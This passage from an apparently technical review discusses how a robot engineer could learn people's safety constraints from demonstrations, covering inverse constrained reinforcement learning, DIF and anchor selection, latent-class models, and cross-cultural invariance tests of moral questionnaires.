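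Their weaker goal is good average results on new tasks, which doesn't require knowing the cost in places where no one has a reason to go. Halving the tolerated error still takes four times as many tasks.

Good average results may be enough for training a robot, but not for comparing groups by their learned constraints. Two groups with the same constraint can easily produce different learned constraints if they did different tasks. Comparing the fit of a shared model with that of separate models for each group, as in the likelihood-ratio test, is therefore safer than comparing two learned constraints cell by cell.

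### Setting the reward and varying the payoff

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes how researchers commonly resolve this kind of ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward fits the data. Researchers also combine several sources of data. The easiest source to add is often the demonstrator's own explanation, for example the kosher cook's answer when asked why she went to get another knife.

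The engineer can also set the reward herself, for example by paying people for every plate they put away. This works if they care about little besides the payment. Choices that don't involve a safety limit can show what else they care about. Suppose A will leave a simmering pan unattended if doing so saves at least four minutes, and B will if it saves at least two, so B seems less careful. On harmless errands, though, A will walk up to 20 extra steps to save a minute, while B will walk up to 40. Measured in steps, A's limit is 4 · 20 = 80 and B's is 2 · 40 = 80, so they have the same limit and B values time more. This assumes that walking is equally tiresome for both, which the engineer could check against a third reward, such as money.

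Varying the payoff helps distinguish a limit from a preference. In the restaurant, the household with a cap would still stop at two chipped plates. A penalty that explained this would have to be between 10 and 20 minutes at home but between 30 and 60 in the restaurant, so no single penalty fits both. Lindner and colleagues prove that even when two people obey the same constraints and their rewards are known, there may be no single penalty that explains the behaviour of both. Kim and colleagues' method avoids this difficulty by giving the penalty a different weight in each task.

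A test for a hard limit has to offer a large enough gain for breaking it. Suppose someone has no rule against leaving the pan but dislikes it as much as losing five minutes (k = 5 and β = 1). If leaving saves two minutes, she stays 95% of the time and has a 38% chance of staying on all 20 occasions, as someone with a strict rule would. If leaving saves eight minutes, she stays only 5% of the time and has about a 0.2% chance of staying twice in a row.

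This approach assumes the limit stays the same when the payoff changes, which isn't always true, because people may reasonably accept more risk in an emergency. No finite payoff can distinguish a hard limit from a strong enough dislike. The engineer also shouldn't tempt people into real danger, so she would need a simulated kitchen to test serious hazards, and people may be less careful there because nothing can burn.

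### Choosing anchors

An anchor should be a situation where the engineer has independent reasons to expect all demonstrators to have the same limit. Carrying a full pot of boiling water might qualify, since the water scalds everyone alike and most adults know it. Reaching into a running blender would be a poor anchor because everyone avoids it, so it can't show who is more cautious.

Using more than one anchor helps. A single wrong anchor always fits perfectly, because the caution scale shifts to match it. If the engineer anchors on both the stack and the knife and one is wrong, no shift can match both. The model will then fit badly, so she can at least detect the error.

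When the analyst has no trustworthy anchor, she can assume that most situations don't differ between the groups. Wallin and Huang show how this works for the five items. Among all the shifts that fit the data equally well, she picks the one that minimizes the sum of the absolute differences. That sum is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for the true differences and 3 · 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.6 with the fifth item as anchor. When all items have the same discrimination, the best shift is always the median of the differences. The median here is 0, so the method recovers the true differences.

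The method can also fail. If B had one more rule, the true differences might be (0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the median, 0.6, would give (−0.6, −0.6, 0, 0, 0.2). The engineer would conclude that B is generally more cautious but careless in two situations, when in fact B is equally cautious and has three special rules.

If the analyst instead requires the differences to add up to zero, the original five become (−0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32, 0.52), and every item appears to have DIF. Wallin and Huang stress that the responses alone can't justify either rule.

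*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how researchers can choose anchors from the data and then check them. The researchers tested 61 configurations of language models on 315 requests in ten languages to separate the general difficulty of a language from the extra difficulty of particular requests in it. An increase in one can offset a decrease in the other, as with caution and particular rules.

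They first set aside requests that the models handled safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. For the rest, they calculated a DIF statistic between English and each other language, and chose the 40 requests with the lowest average DIF as anchors. A traditional procedure, which repeatedly removes suspicious requests, had left them with no anchors. They allowed the anchors to differ very slightly between languages. For the other requests, they used a statistical assumption that pulls most differences towards zero but lets a few be large.

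Zhang and colleagues then checked the anchors in several ways. Logistic regression, which doesn't depend on their model's scale, gave a lower median DIF statistic for the anchors (20.0) than for the other candidates (51.8). But the anchors still showed non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates.

They also refitted the model nine times, each time replacing English with a different reference language. The ranking of the models by safety changed little, with an average correlation of 0.88 between versions. The lists of the 100 largest request-specific gaps were less stable. Two lists shared about 55 entries on average, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

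The most informative check was a simulation that set which requests had differential item functioning (DIF) and ran the selection procedure 300 times under each condition. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF.

| Requests with DIF | Differences in both directions | All differences in one direction | Anchors chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | about 10% |
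| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | about 25% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | about 40% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | about 50% |

When the differences went in both directions, the procedure worked well even if half the requests had DIF. When they all went in one direction and half the requests had DIF, it did worse than a random choice. With half the requests affected again, but a mixture like the one they estimated from their real data, 27% of the anchors had DIF. That estimate came from a model that already used their anchors, so they treat this result only as a consistency check.

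An engineer should expect a group with additional rules to differ from other groups in one direction. Nearly all the special rules of a kosher household, for example, make its members refrain more often. If such rules affect many of the recorded situations, anchors chosen from the data are likely to include some of those situations. The engineer would do better to use two or three situations that she has independent reasons to trust as anchors.

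## Finding different constraints when the groups are unknown

The tests for known groups only help if the engineer has picked the right groups. Recordings may be labeled with the demonstrator's country, age or profession, but a constraint may not depend on any of these. Suppose 10% of the households in one country and 4% in another keep kosher, and nobody recorded which ones. When using the meat knife would save four minutes, the kosher households avoid it 99% of the time and the others 38% of the time. The averages for the two countries are then 44% and 40%. Comparing countries would show this gap of four percentage points but miss the 61-point gap between kosher and other households within each country.

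Educational testers face the same problem. According to *Module 41 Differential Functioning IV Latent DIF* (2015), a teaching text for the field, the usual analysis of differential item functioning (DIF) assumes that each recorded group is homogeneous, which isn't always true. When researchers let the responses determine the groups instead, those groups were often only weakly related to the recorded trait, such as gender, that the researchers had linked to DIF.

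### Splitting people on recorded traits

If the engineer has recorded many traits but doesn't know which matter, she can use recursive partitioning. The program fits one model to all the demonstrators and checks whether the model's parameters vary with each trait. It splits the demonstrators where the change is clearest, then repeats this within each group until it finds no further significant change.

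Suppose people from two countries had 400 chances to leave a simmering pan, all with the same payoff. The two countries behave identically, but experience matters:

| Years of cooking | Stayed with the pan |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 90 of 100 |
| 3 to 5 | 90 of 100 |
| 6 to 10 | 60 of 100 |
| More than 10 | 60 of 100 |

Splitting the cooks by country gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of T = 0. Splitting them after two, five and ten years of experience gives 18.3, 50.6 and 15.0, so the program splits after five years and then makes no further splits. The engineer didn't have to guess the cutoff, but she still has to find out what it means, since experienced cooks may know which pans are safe to leave.

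Wallin and Huang describe two versions of the method for test items. A Rasch tree fits a Rasch model, which is a logistic model in which all items have the same discrimination, and splits people wherever the item parameters, taken together, change. Item-focused trees split people separately for each item, so stack height could depend on age while knife use depends on religion. Because a tree program picks the best of many possible splits, the p-value has to account for the whole search. A T of 50.6 would still be significant after any reasonable correction, but a T of 5 might not be.

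Trees can also find rules that depend on a combination of traits, such as one that only households with both a gas stove and a toddler follow. But a tree can't split on whether a household keeps kosher if nobody asked.

### Estimating classes that nobody recorded

A mixture item response model can find groups without any recorded traits. It assumes that people belong to hidden classes, and that class g makes up a share π_g of the population. The probability of one person's responses is then

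P(responses) = Σ π_g · P(responses | class g)

Within each class, the responses follow the logistic model with that class's intercepts. Like MOCI, the program alternates between calculating each person's probability of belonging to each class and updating the shares and the item parameters.

In the country where 10% of households keep kosher, a household that leaves the meat knife alone once has a 22% probability of being in the kosher class. After three such occasions the probability is 66%, and after five it is 93%. If a household refrains three times and then uses the knife on the cheese, the probability falls to 3%. Wallin and Huang advise against assigning everyone to their most probable class and then treating the classes as known, because this discards the uncertainty. If the program had three recordings per household and classified as kosher those that left the knife alone each time,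 about a third of those classifications would be wrong.

Finding more than one class doesn't establish DIF. Careful and relaxed households would form two classes even if they had the same item parameters and differed only in caution. Wallin and Huang show that such a model is equivalent to a single-class model in which the trait has an unusual distribution, in this case one with two peaks. They suggest comparing three models: a single class, classes that differ only in the trait, and classes that also differ in some item parameters. A robot's engineer would care about both kinds of difference, because both affect people's limits.

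The hidden classes also need a common scale, and the engineer may not know any anchors. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (Wallin, Chen and Moustaki, 2023) estimates the classes and anchors together by penalizing every nonzero item difference. In simulations with two classes, 500 or 1,000 people and 25 or 50 items, 40% of the items had DIF. The method found nearly all of them and never flagged an item without DIF, even when one class held only 10% of the people. Knowing everyone's true class would have improved these results only slightly. All the differences went in the same direction, as a kosher household's would, but they affected fewer than half of the items. The researchers also gave the method the number of classes.

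They then applied the method to a real university test on which some students had run out of time, though no one had recorded which ones. The method found the affected questions and students without outside information. The results agreed with an earlier analysis that had used a second version of the test with the late questions moved earlier.

### How many classes there are

Adding a class always lets the model fit at least as well, so the fit alone can't determine the number. Wallin and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for every parameter:

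BIC = −2 · log-likelihood + ln(N) · p

N is the number of people and p is the number of free parameters. The analyst fits the model with one class, two classes and so on, and keeps the version with the lowest BIC.

The BIC can miss real classes in small datasets. Shah and colleagues fitted MOCI with one and with two types of preference to walkers who really had two. The second type raised the log-likelihood by only 0.033 per trajectory. With 20 trajectories, as in their main experiment, this lowers the first term of the BIC by 1.3. But the second type adds five parameters (four terrain weights and the type's share of the walkers), which raise the penalty term by 5 · ln(20) ≈ 15. Selecting by BIC would therefore give one type. At the same gain per trajectory, it would take about 470 trajectories to give two.

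A likelihood-ratio test for an extra class can't use the usual chi-square table. If the class doesn't exist, its share is zero, the edge of the permitted range, and its other parameters can take any value without affecting the fit. Wallin and Huang write that simulated p-values could help, as long as each simulated dataset goes through the whole procedure, including the choice of the number of classes. They also recommend starting the program from many different guesses, since it can settle on a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall.

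The opposite error is to find classes that don't exist. In *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model* (2011), Alexeev, Templin and Cohen simulated a single class of people answering items with different discriminations. When they fitted a mixture of Rasch models, they needed more than one class to describe the data.

For example, suppose that in a kitchen, caution strongly affects how people treat pans (a = 2) and weakly affects how they treat knives (a = 0.5), with intercepts of zero. The logit of refraining is then 1.5 higher for pans than for knives for someone with a caution of 1, and 1.5 lower for someone with a caution of −1. A Rasch model requires this difference to be the same for everyone in a class. The program can therefore fit the data better with two classes, one that refrains more with pans and one that refrains more with knives, even though everyone follows the same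 model.

A wrong assumption about the trait's distribution can have the same effect. If most people are fairly cautious and a few are extremely careless, a program that fits bell curves may add a class to cover the careless end. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* points out that researchers use the same fit statistics whether the classes are real groups or only approximate an oddly shaped distribution. According to *Nonnormality and a Small Latent Class in Growth Mixture Modeling*, the false classes tend to be very small, but a real class of kosher households would be very small too.

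Even a stable class of demonstrators may reflect something other than shared constraints, such as being tired that day. Survey researchers, for example, use mixture models to separate attentive respondents from careless ones, as *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* describes. *Disentangling Qualitatively Different Faking Strategies in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* questions whether the three classes in an earlier study of job applicants reflect honesty, slight faking and extreme faking. The engineer should therefore ask some members of each class why they act as they do.

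She would also need many demonstrators. Sen and Cohen (2022) found in *The Impact of Sample Size and Various Other Factors on Estimation* that mixture models for yes-or-no items required more than 2,000 respondents for stable results, even on short tests. Robotics datasets rarely have that many demonstrators, though each person can supply many more decisions than a short test has items.

### Sorting demonstrations by constraint

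In 2023, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, brought hidden classes to constraint learning. Their method, MMICRL, assumes that several types of demonstrator earn the same reward but obey different constraints. Trucks and cars, for example, should keep different distances from the vehicle in front. Leaving out a weighting exponent, the probability of a trajectory ξ from type z is proportional to

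exp(R(ξ)) · φ_z(ξ)

R(ξ) is the common reward. The second factor, φ_z(ξ), is the product of the probabilities that each step is safe for type z, so it is zero if any step is certainly forbidden.

The recordings don't show which type of demonstrator produced them, so the program has to sort them. It simulates trajectories with one policy per type and uses them to estimate each type's density, which is how often that type is in a given state and takes a given action. It then assigns each recorded trajectory to the type under which the whole trajectory has the highest density. The sorting relies on a theorem that only one policy can produce a given density, so types that behave differently must have different densities.

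Using whole trajectories matters because a truck and a car may behave alike on an empty road. Suppose each step is 1.5 times as likely under one type as under the other. A single step gives that type a probability of only 60%, but 20 steps give odds of 3,325 to 1. Both this calculation and the program treat the steps as independent, so the real evidence is weaker.

Next, the program updates each type's constraint from the trajectories it has assigned to that type. It raises φ for steps in the recordings and lowers it for steps that the type's current policy takes, so the changes cancel where the recordings and the policy agree. Anwar, Malik and colleagues introduced this likelihood method for a single constraint.

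Finally, the program improves each policy by maximising the reward plus a bonus for behaviour typical of its type, subject to the new constraint. To compute the bonus, the program picks from each trajectory the step that is most typical of that trajectory's type and least typical of the others. These steps serve as examples. The bonus is larger when a policy's steps resemble its own type's examples and smaller when they resemble another type's. The program then generates new trajectories, sorts the recordings again, and repeats the process until the policies reproduce the recordings.

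This bonus is useful for learning distinct policies, but it rewards differences between the types. The method also assumes that no two types have the same policy. Finding two different constraints with it is therefore not evidence that the demonstrators had different constraints.

### How well the sorting worked

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. Each came in two types, one constrained from going too far in one direction and the other from going too far in the opposite direction. They compared the method with MEICRL, which pools all the recordings, and InfoGAIL-ICRL, which sorts single steps instead of whole trajectories. The table gives the share of runs that violated each type's constraint, averaged over three random seeds.

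| Robot | MEICRL (pooled) | InfoGAIL-ICRL (sorts steps) | MMICRL (sorts trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% and 50% | 25% and 93% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 34% and 37% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 73% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
| Walker | 100% and 100% | 100% and 0% | 31% and 25% |

The pooled results fit the argument from the four-route room, since each type enters the region that is closed to the other. MMICRL did much better on Half-Cheetah and Ant, but it still broke the constraints often on Swimmer and Walker. Those figures are imprecise because they come from only three seeds. On Walker, the violation rates were 31% and 25%, each with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

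The researchers also used four layouts of a 7-by-7 grid, three with two types of walker and one with three types. The pooled methods recovered only one constraint in each layout. InfoGAIL-ICRL often failed to reach the goal, while MMICRL recovered the separate constraints and produced routes much like the experts'. The engineer has to choose the number of types in advance, and choosing too few is the worse mistake. The program got one constraint wrong when it was set to look for two types and three existed, but setting it to look for three when there were two did no visible harm.

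In another test, the researchers gave a random 20% of the trajectories wrong labels in the first round of training. The program corrected the errors in later rounds and ended with about the same performance. This shows that it can recover from some early errors, although starting with 80% of the labels correct is still fairly good.

The most realistic test used a driving simulator built from recordings of German highways. One type of car had to stay at least 20 metres from other cars and the other type at least 40. The learned policy for the first type always kept more than 20 metres away, and the one for the second type mostly kept more than 40. Qiao and colleagues call these results preliminary. A program that pooled all the demonstrations and forbade only what no car did would have learned the 20-metre limit for everyone, which is too close for the second type.

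However, robots that are blocked in opposite directions are easy to tell apart, while a kosher cook differs from her neighbours in perhaps one step out of 500. At the rates in the knife example, leaving the meat knife alone once gives odds of 2.6 to 1 that she is kosher. If the estimated densities were wrong by 0.5% per step in the other direction, the errors over 500 steps would multiply to odds of 12 to 1 that she isn't, and she could easily end up in the wrong group. The engineer can reduce this risk by sorting demonstrators only by what they do when a limit is at stake.

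### Two opposite assumptions

Most work since 2023 has returned to estimating a single constraint. *ILCL* (2025) extends constraint learning to rules about how events unfold over time, but it estimates one constraint from each dataset. Liu and colleagues discuss methods that give each agent its own constraint when several act together, which is a different problem from sorting recordings of people who acted alone. The short-term open questions they list include constraints that change over time and constraints for language models, but not how to test whether demonstrators share a constraint.

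MOCI, from 2026, assumes that demonstrators have separate rewards and a shared constraint, whereas MMICRL assumes a shared reward and separate constraints. Either assumption can hold on the same road, depending on the constraint, since all drivers share a speed limit but trucks need longer gaps than cars.

Neither method tests its assumption. From A's and B's trips in the room with four routes, MMICRL can find two different sets of forbidden cells, while MOCI can explain the same trips with a shared ban on cell 2 and separate dislikes. If the dislikes are strong enough, the two explanations fit the trips equally well.

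An engineer could compare both with a model that lets rewards and constraints each differ between groups. No published study appears to have done so. The sketch below follows the three-way comparison for test items.

| Model | Reward | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | Same for all | Same for all |
| Preferences differ (as in MOCI) | One per type | Same for all |
| Constraints differ (as in MMICRL) | Same for all | One per type |
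| Both differ | One per type | One per type |

She would fit all four models to the same recordings, with the same number of types and without MMICRL's bonus for distinctive behaviour. If the last model fits clearly better than the second, the types probably need different constraints, after allowing for different preferences. To decide what counts as clearly better, she would simulate recordings from the second model and run them through the whole procedure, including the sorting.

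The comparison only works if the data can separate the two explanations. In the last model, the probability of a trajectory from type k is proportional to

exp(R_k(ξ) + ln φ_k(ξ))

so the recordings determine only the sum of the reward and the logarithm of the safety term. This is the ambiguity between a preference and a limit again, now separately for each type.

Varying the payoffs helps distinguish a stricter constraint from a lower value placed on time. Suppose the logit of the probability that a demonstrator leaves a pan unattended is βr − k, where r is the minutes saved, β is the value the demonstrator places on each minute, and k is the resistance to leaving. The first type of demonstrator has β = 0.5 and k = 3. The second type leaves the pan less often, either because it has a stricter constraint (k = 5) or because it values time less (β = 0.25).

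| Type | Leaves to save 2 minutes | Leaves to save 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First type | 12% | 73% |
| Second type, stricter limit | 2% | 27% |
| Second type, values time less | 8% | 27% |

If every recorded chance saved eight minutes, the engineer could not tell the two explanations apart. If the records also included 100 chances to save two minutes, she would expect about two crossings under one explanation and eight under the other. She would still need harmless choices or a known reward to tell whether the resistance k is a limit or a dislike. She would also need at least one anchor, and every type would have to face the situations she wants to compare.

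Finding different constraints also requires several recordings from each person and knowing which recordings came from the same person. Suppose half the people in the four-route room follow A's rules, half follow B's, and each person makes one trip. A quarter of the trips then go through cell 1, a quarter through cell 3 and half through cell 4. A single type of person who finds cell 4 twice as attractive as cell 1 or cell 3 would produce the same pattern. But if everyone makes two trips, 12.5% of people in the single type would use both cell 1 and cell 3, while nobody who follows A's or B's rules would. If 23 people made two trips each and none used both cells, that would be enough to reject the single type at the 5% level.

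The engineer usually knows who made each recording, even when she doesn't know which group that person belongs to. MOCI and MMICRL don't use this information, because they sort each trajectory separately. She can add up the evidence from all of a person's trajectories before assigning a type, which would make it harder to mistake a kosher cook for her neighbour.

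## Moral questionnaires across countries

Psychologists have tested moral questionnaires for measurement invariance across dozens of countries. Respondents state opinions instead of acting, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people behave in a kitchen. Still, they show how often a set of moral questions works the same way in different countries, and which kinds of question tend not to.

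### The original questionnaire in 27 countries

Hundreds of studies have used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which comes from a theory that traces moral judgments to five concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes its two kinds of question. Some ask how relevant a consideration is to deciding what is wrong, such as "whether or not some people were treated differently from others". Others ask how much the respondent agrees with a judgment, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". The second example is close to a constraint because it forbids something whatever the consequences.

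The developers validated the questionnaire mainly on volunteers from Western countries who had found it online. A broader test, published in 2020, used answers from students in 27 countries on five continents. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review of personality measures, cites the test's failure as a sign that there is little evidence for the five foundations outside Western societies.

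Between 139 and 411 students per country answered a short form with 20 questions, four for each foundation. The researchers divided the countries into three sets of nine, each covering nearly all regions of the world. If the model failed in the first set, they could revise it using that set and test the revision on the second.

The model failed in all nine countries of the first set, each time producing an impossible correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. This usually means that a model contains more traits than the answers can tell apart. The researchers then pooled the nine countries and allowed questions to be associated with foundations other than the intended one. Only 10 of the 20 questions were most strongly associated with their intended foundation. The question about compassion, for example, was more strongly associated with fairness than with care.

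The revised model ran in six countries of the second set (China, Morocco, Peru, Spain, Thailand and Ukraine), with 1,906 students in total.

| What the six countries share | CFI | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (configural) | 0.870 | |
| Also loadings (metric) | 0.819 | 0.051 |
| Also intercepts (scalar) | 0.621 | 0.198 |
| Also error variances (strict) | 0.492 | 0.129 |

The researchers wanted a starting comparative fit index (CFI) of at least 0.95, and the usual criterion allows a drop of no more than 0.01 at each step. No level of measurement invariance met these standards. Fit dropped most when the intercepts were held equal across countries, apparently because people with the same moral concerns answered particular questions differently depending on their country. In the third set, the revised model ran in only two of the nine countries.

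The researchers list several possible explanations besides culture. They paid their students, whereas the original volunteers had taken part out of interest. Everyone got the questions in the same order, which may have inflated the correlations between neighbouring questions. The short form had too few questions to separate the effect of the question format from that of the foundation. A few hundred people per country may also be too few for such a complicated model. However, at least some of the survey data were usable, because two other questionnaires in the same survey did better. One of them, about general beliefs about the world, failed to run in only two countries. An international team had developed it from the start.

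### The same form in two blocs

Doğruyol and colleagues, in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* (2019), reached a much more favourable conclusion with the short form. They divided data from 30 societies into two groups, WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD. The five-factor model fitted both groups, but the loadings differed, so the results supported configural but not metric invariance.

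The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Doğruyol and colleagues tested whether the five foundations exist in both groups, and found that they do. The 27-country study tested whether researchers can compare scores between countries, and neither study's results support doing so.

Two large groups also give a program far more data per group than 27 small ones, so impossible estimates are less likely. But pooling countries can create a pattern that exists in none of them. Suppose that within each of two equally large countries, the answers to two questions are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. If one country's average is a point higher on both questions, the pooled answers correlate at 0.2, because the gap between the countries adds 0.25 to the covariance and to both variances. The researchers in the 27-country study removed such gaps before pooling.

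Atari and colleagues object to dividing societies into two blocs because societies differ by degrees. They also report that an earlier comparison of Iran and the United States failed at the configural level. A model can fit two blocs and still fail for a particular pair of countries, and an engineer who sorted all her households into "Western" and "other" would face the same problem.

### A questionnaire written for more countries

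Atari and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire to address these problems. They split fairness into equality (similar shares for everyone) and proportionality (rewards according to contribution), which brought the number of foundations to six. They also dropped the questions about relevance. They started with 116 candidate statements and removed weak ones after trials in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested the remaining 50 statements on 3,902 adults in 19 other countries, in six languages, and kept 36.

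The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.896 across the 19 countries. Atari and colleagues call this strong evidence of configural invariance, although it's below the 0.95 threshold used in the 27-country study. The model's other fit measures were better.

For the loadings and intercepts, they used a method called alignment, which doesn't require exact equality. It chooses each country's average and spread on a foundation so that a few parameters may differ a lot while most hardly differ at all. A common rule of thumb accepts a comparison of averages if no more than 25% of the parameters differ significantly. With six statements and 19 countries, each foundation has 114 intercepts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

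| Foundation | Intercepts that differ, out of 114 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

Almost none of the loadings differed. Five foundations passed, although loyalty would have failed if one more intercept had differed. Purity clearly failed, and Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing countries on it. The statement that differed most was about treating the human body like a temple.

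This is a great improvement on the original, but alignment makes the test easier to pass. Alignment relies on most parameters being alike, as do the methods for choosing anchors from the data. If a country has extra rules that affect most of the purity statements, alignment could make these rules look like a generally higher concern with purity. With only about 205 people per country, the tests would also miss many moderate differences.

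The contrast between care and purity is the most interesting result for safety limits. Purity is about "avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation", which is roughly what the kosher cook's knife rule is about. Care is about other people's suffering and seems closer to physical safety. But the care statements are mostly about compassion, such as comforting people who are going through something hard, and not about what someone must never do, so the result may not mean that limits on causing harm are more comparable across countries than rules about contamination.

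Some AI researchers already rely on the new version. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), a study of moral bias in language models, describes the questionnaire's measurement invariance as demonstrated. *D3CODE* (2024), a dataset of judgments about offensive text, uses the questionnaire to score annotators on all six foundations because it has been validated across cultures. For purity, this reliance goes beyond the evidence.

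Newer studies mostly examine one country or language at a time. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Frisari, 2026) tested the six-factor structure of a Spanish version, starting with 956 people. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) describes a plan to test a German version, including its measurement invariance, on about 1,200 people. Such studies can show that a questionnaire works in one country, but scores from that country may still not be comparable with scores from elsewhere.

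### Forces of evil and harm to the innocent

Approximate methods also made a comparison possible in *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups*. Moral vitalism is the belief that good and evil are real forces that can influence people. The researchers gave 3,202 students statements such as "There are underlying forces of good and evil in this world". For the five statements they kept, requiring equal loadings across groups lowered the CFI by 0.045. Letting two loadings vary reduced the drop to 0.011, which they accepted with reservations. The requirement of equal intercepts failed even when they relaxed the loadings further.

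They then replaced exact equality with a Bayesian model whose prior puts nearly all differences between the countries' parameters below 0.2. The model passes if a fit statistic is above 0.05 (a perfect fit would give 0.5). The statistic was 0.060 with approximately equal loadings, but fell almost to zero when the intercepts also had to be approximately equal. It rose to 0.061 after the researchers loosened three of the five intercepts, though their discussion mentions loosening only one. They conclude that partial scalar invariance holds approximately and that countries' averages can be compared. The model passed only narrowly, and the common scale depends heavily on the two statements whose intercepts stayed close. The averages hardly depended on the method, since those from the rejected exact model correlated at 0.99 with the final ones.

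The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale comes closest to covering situations in which crossing a limit would bring a benefit. Four of its nine statements are about harming innocent people for a greater good, for example by torturing someone to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages* (Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 translations with the English original. Eight of them, including the Chinese, German and Polish ones, failed at the configural level. The Russian version reached only that level, and the French, Italian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish versions reached the metric level. No translation reached the scalar level.

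Oshiro and colleagues also estimated how much these differences affect total scores. The total for the four statements about harm runs from 4 to 28. Differences in how the statements work, apart from any difference in the trait, shift the Portuguese total by 2.65 points relative to the English one. Three of the four Hungarian statements differ noticeably, but the differences cancel out, so the Hungarian total shifts by only 0.05 points.

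Another weakness of the scale as a measure of limits is that each statement describes a fixed benefit. Someone who rejects torture even to save hundreds of people may have a firm limit, or may doubt that torture would produce the information needed to save them.

### Groups within one country

Scores tend to be more comparable between groups within a country. A study of 2,282 Swedish adults used the original 30-question questionnaire to compare people by sex, age, education, income, religiosity and politics. Most comparisons met the usual criterion for scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and intercepts. The main exceptions were people with very little education or very low incomes, for whom even the factor structure fitted poorly. The study didn't record where people or their parents were born, so it can't show whether immigrants answered differently.

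The study also asked 607 of the Swedes about liberty. In a model with liberty as one trait, requiring equal intercepts for left, centre and right lowered the CFI by about 0.03. The drop was only 0.008 when the model had separate traits for freedom from government and freedom of lifestyle. The apparent DIF came from combining two traits that matter to different people. An engineer could make the same mistake by treating all rules about knives as one kind of caution, when some are about cuts and others about religion.

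Wild, Fobi and Möhring, in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025), analysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana to the revised questionnaire. A model with six foundations fitted the data well (CFI 0.980), but the purity statements had a reliability of 0.58, below the 0.70 the researchers treat as acceptable. Reliability measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people. They suggest that the statements may not capture purity properly in Ghana, and recommend differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, which tests whether people with the same underlying values answer a statement differently, between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and other countries.

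Wild and colleagues tested invariance only between men and women. The CFI fell from 0.967 to 0.959 over all the steps, so even strict invariance held. Women still scored higher on care, averaging 4.29 out of 5 compared with 4.12 for men. If the statements had been safety limits, men and women would have passed the test despite having different limits.

The next table shows what each questionnaire result would imply for recorded situations if people's behaviour followed the same pattern as their answers. Nobody has tested whether it does.

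| Questionnaire and groups | Level that held | If the questions were safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 27 countries | None | No common caution score. The engineer would have to model each country separately. |
| Original, two blocs | Configural | Both blocs see the same dangers, but caution affects their behaviour to different degrees. |
| Oxford scale, 14 translations | None for eight, configural for one, metric for five | At best, she could compare how caution changes with experience, but not which group is stricter. |
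| Revised, 19 countries | Approximately scalar, except for purity | She could compare average caution for five kinds of limit, but would need separate rules for contamination. |
| Moral vitalism, 28 groups | Approximately and partly scalar | She could compare average caution, with a few situations as anchors. |
| Original, groups in Sweden | Scalar for most | She could estimate most situations from everyone's data, then check who is more cautious. |
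| Revised, men and women in Ghana | Strict | She could compare even raw counts of crossings. |

### Translation and response style

A test can fail because a question's meaning changed in translation, even if people agree about right and wrong. Atari and colleagues mention that the statement "I would call some acts wrong on the grounds that they are unnatural" was hard to translate for the comparison of Iran and the United States. If the Persian word for "unnatural" were harsher, Iranians would agree with the statement less often than Americans who hold the same moral views. A bad translation usually affects one question in one language, so it would look like differential item functioning (DIF) in that question.

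Careful translation doesn't solve the problem. One group of translators produced each new version of the Oxford scale, and a second group translated it back into English. They discussed the discrepancies, tested the result on two non-academics, and let local researchers adjust it. (The Turkish version came from an earlier study.) Bilingual experts who reviewed the translations for Oshiro and colleagues reported only grammatical problems, and only in the Hungarian and Spanish versions. Yet the Spanish version reached metric invariance, while the Chinese and German ones failed at the first step.

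Translation can't fully explain the failure across the 27 countries either, because six of them used the questionnaire in English: the United States, Canada, England, Kenya, India and Singapore. The original model failed in the United States, Kenya and India, the revised one failed in Canada and England, and only Singapore gave usable estimates. Since the model failed even in the country where most of the original volunteers lived, much of the problem is probably due to the short form or the theory rather than cultural differences.

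Response style is a different problem because it can affect every question at once. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which psychologists call acquiescence. Suppose people in two countries believe equally strongly in forces of good and evil, but those in one country add half a point to every answer. If agreement always counts as belief and all the loadings are equal, their belief will seem stronger by the same amount on every statement. The data will pass the test for scalar invariance, and the researchers will report impact where none exists.

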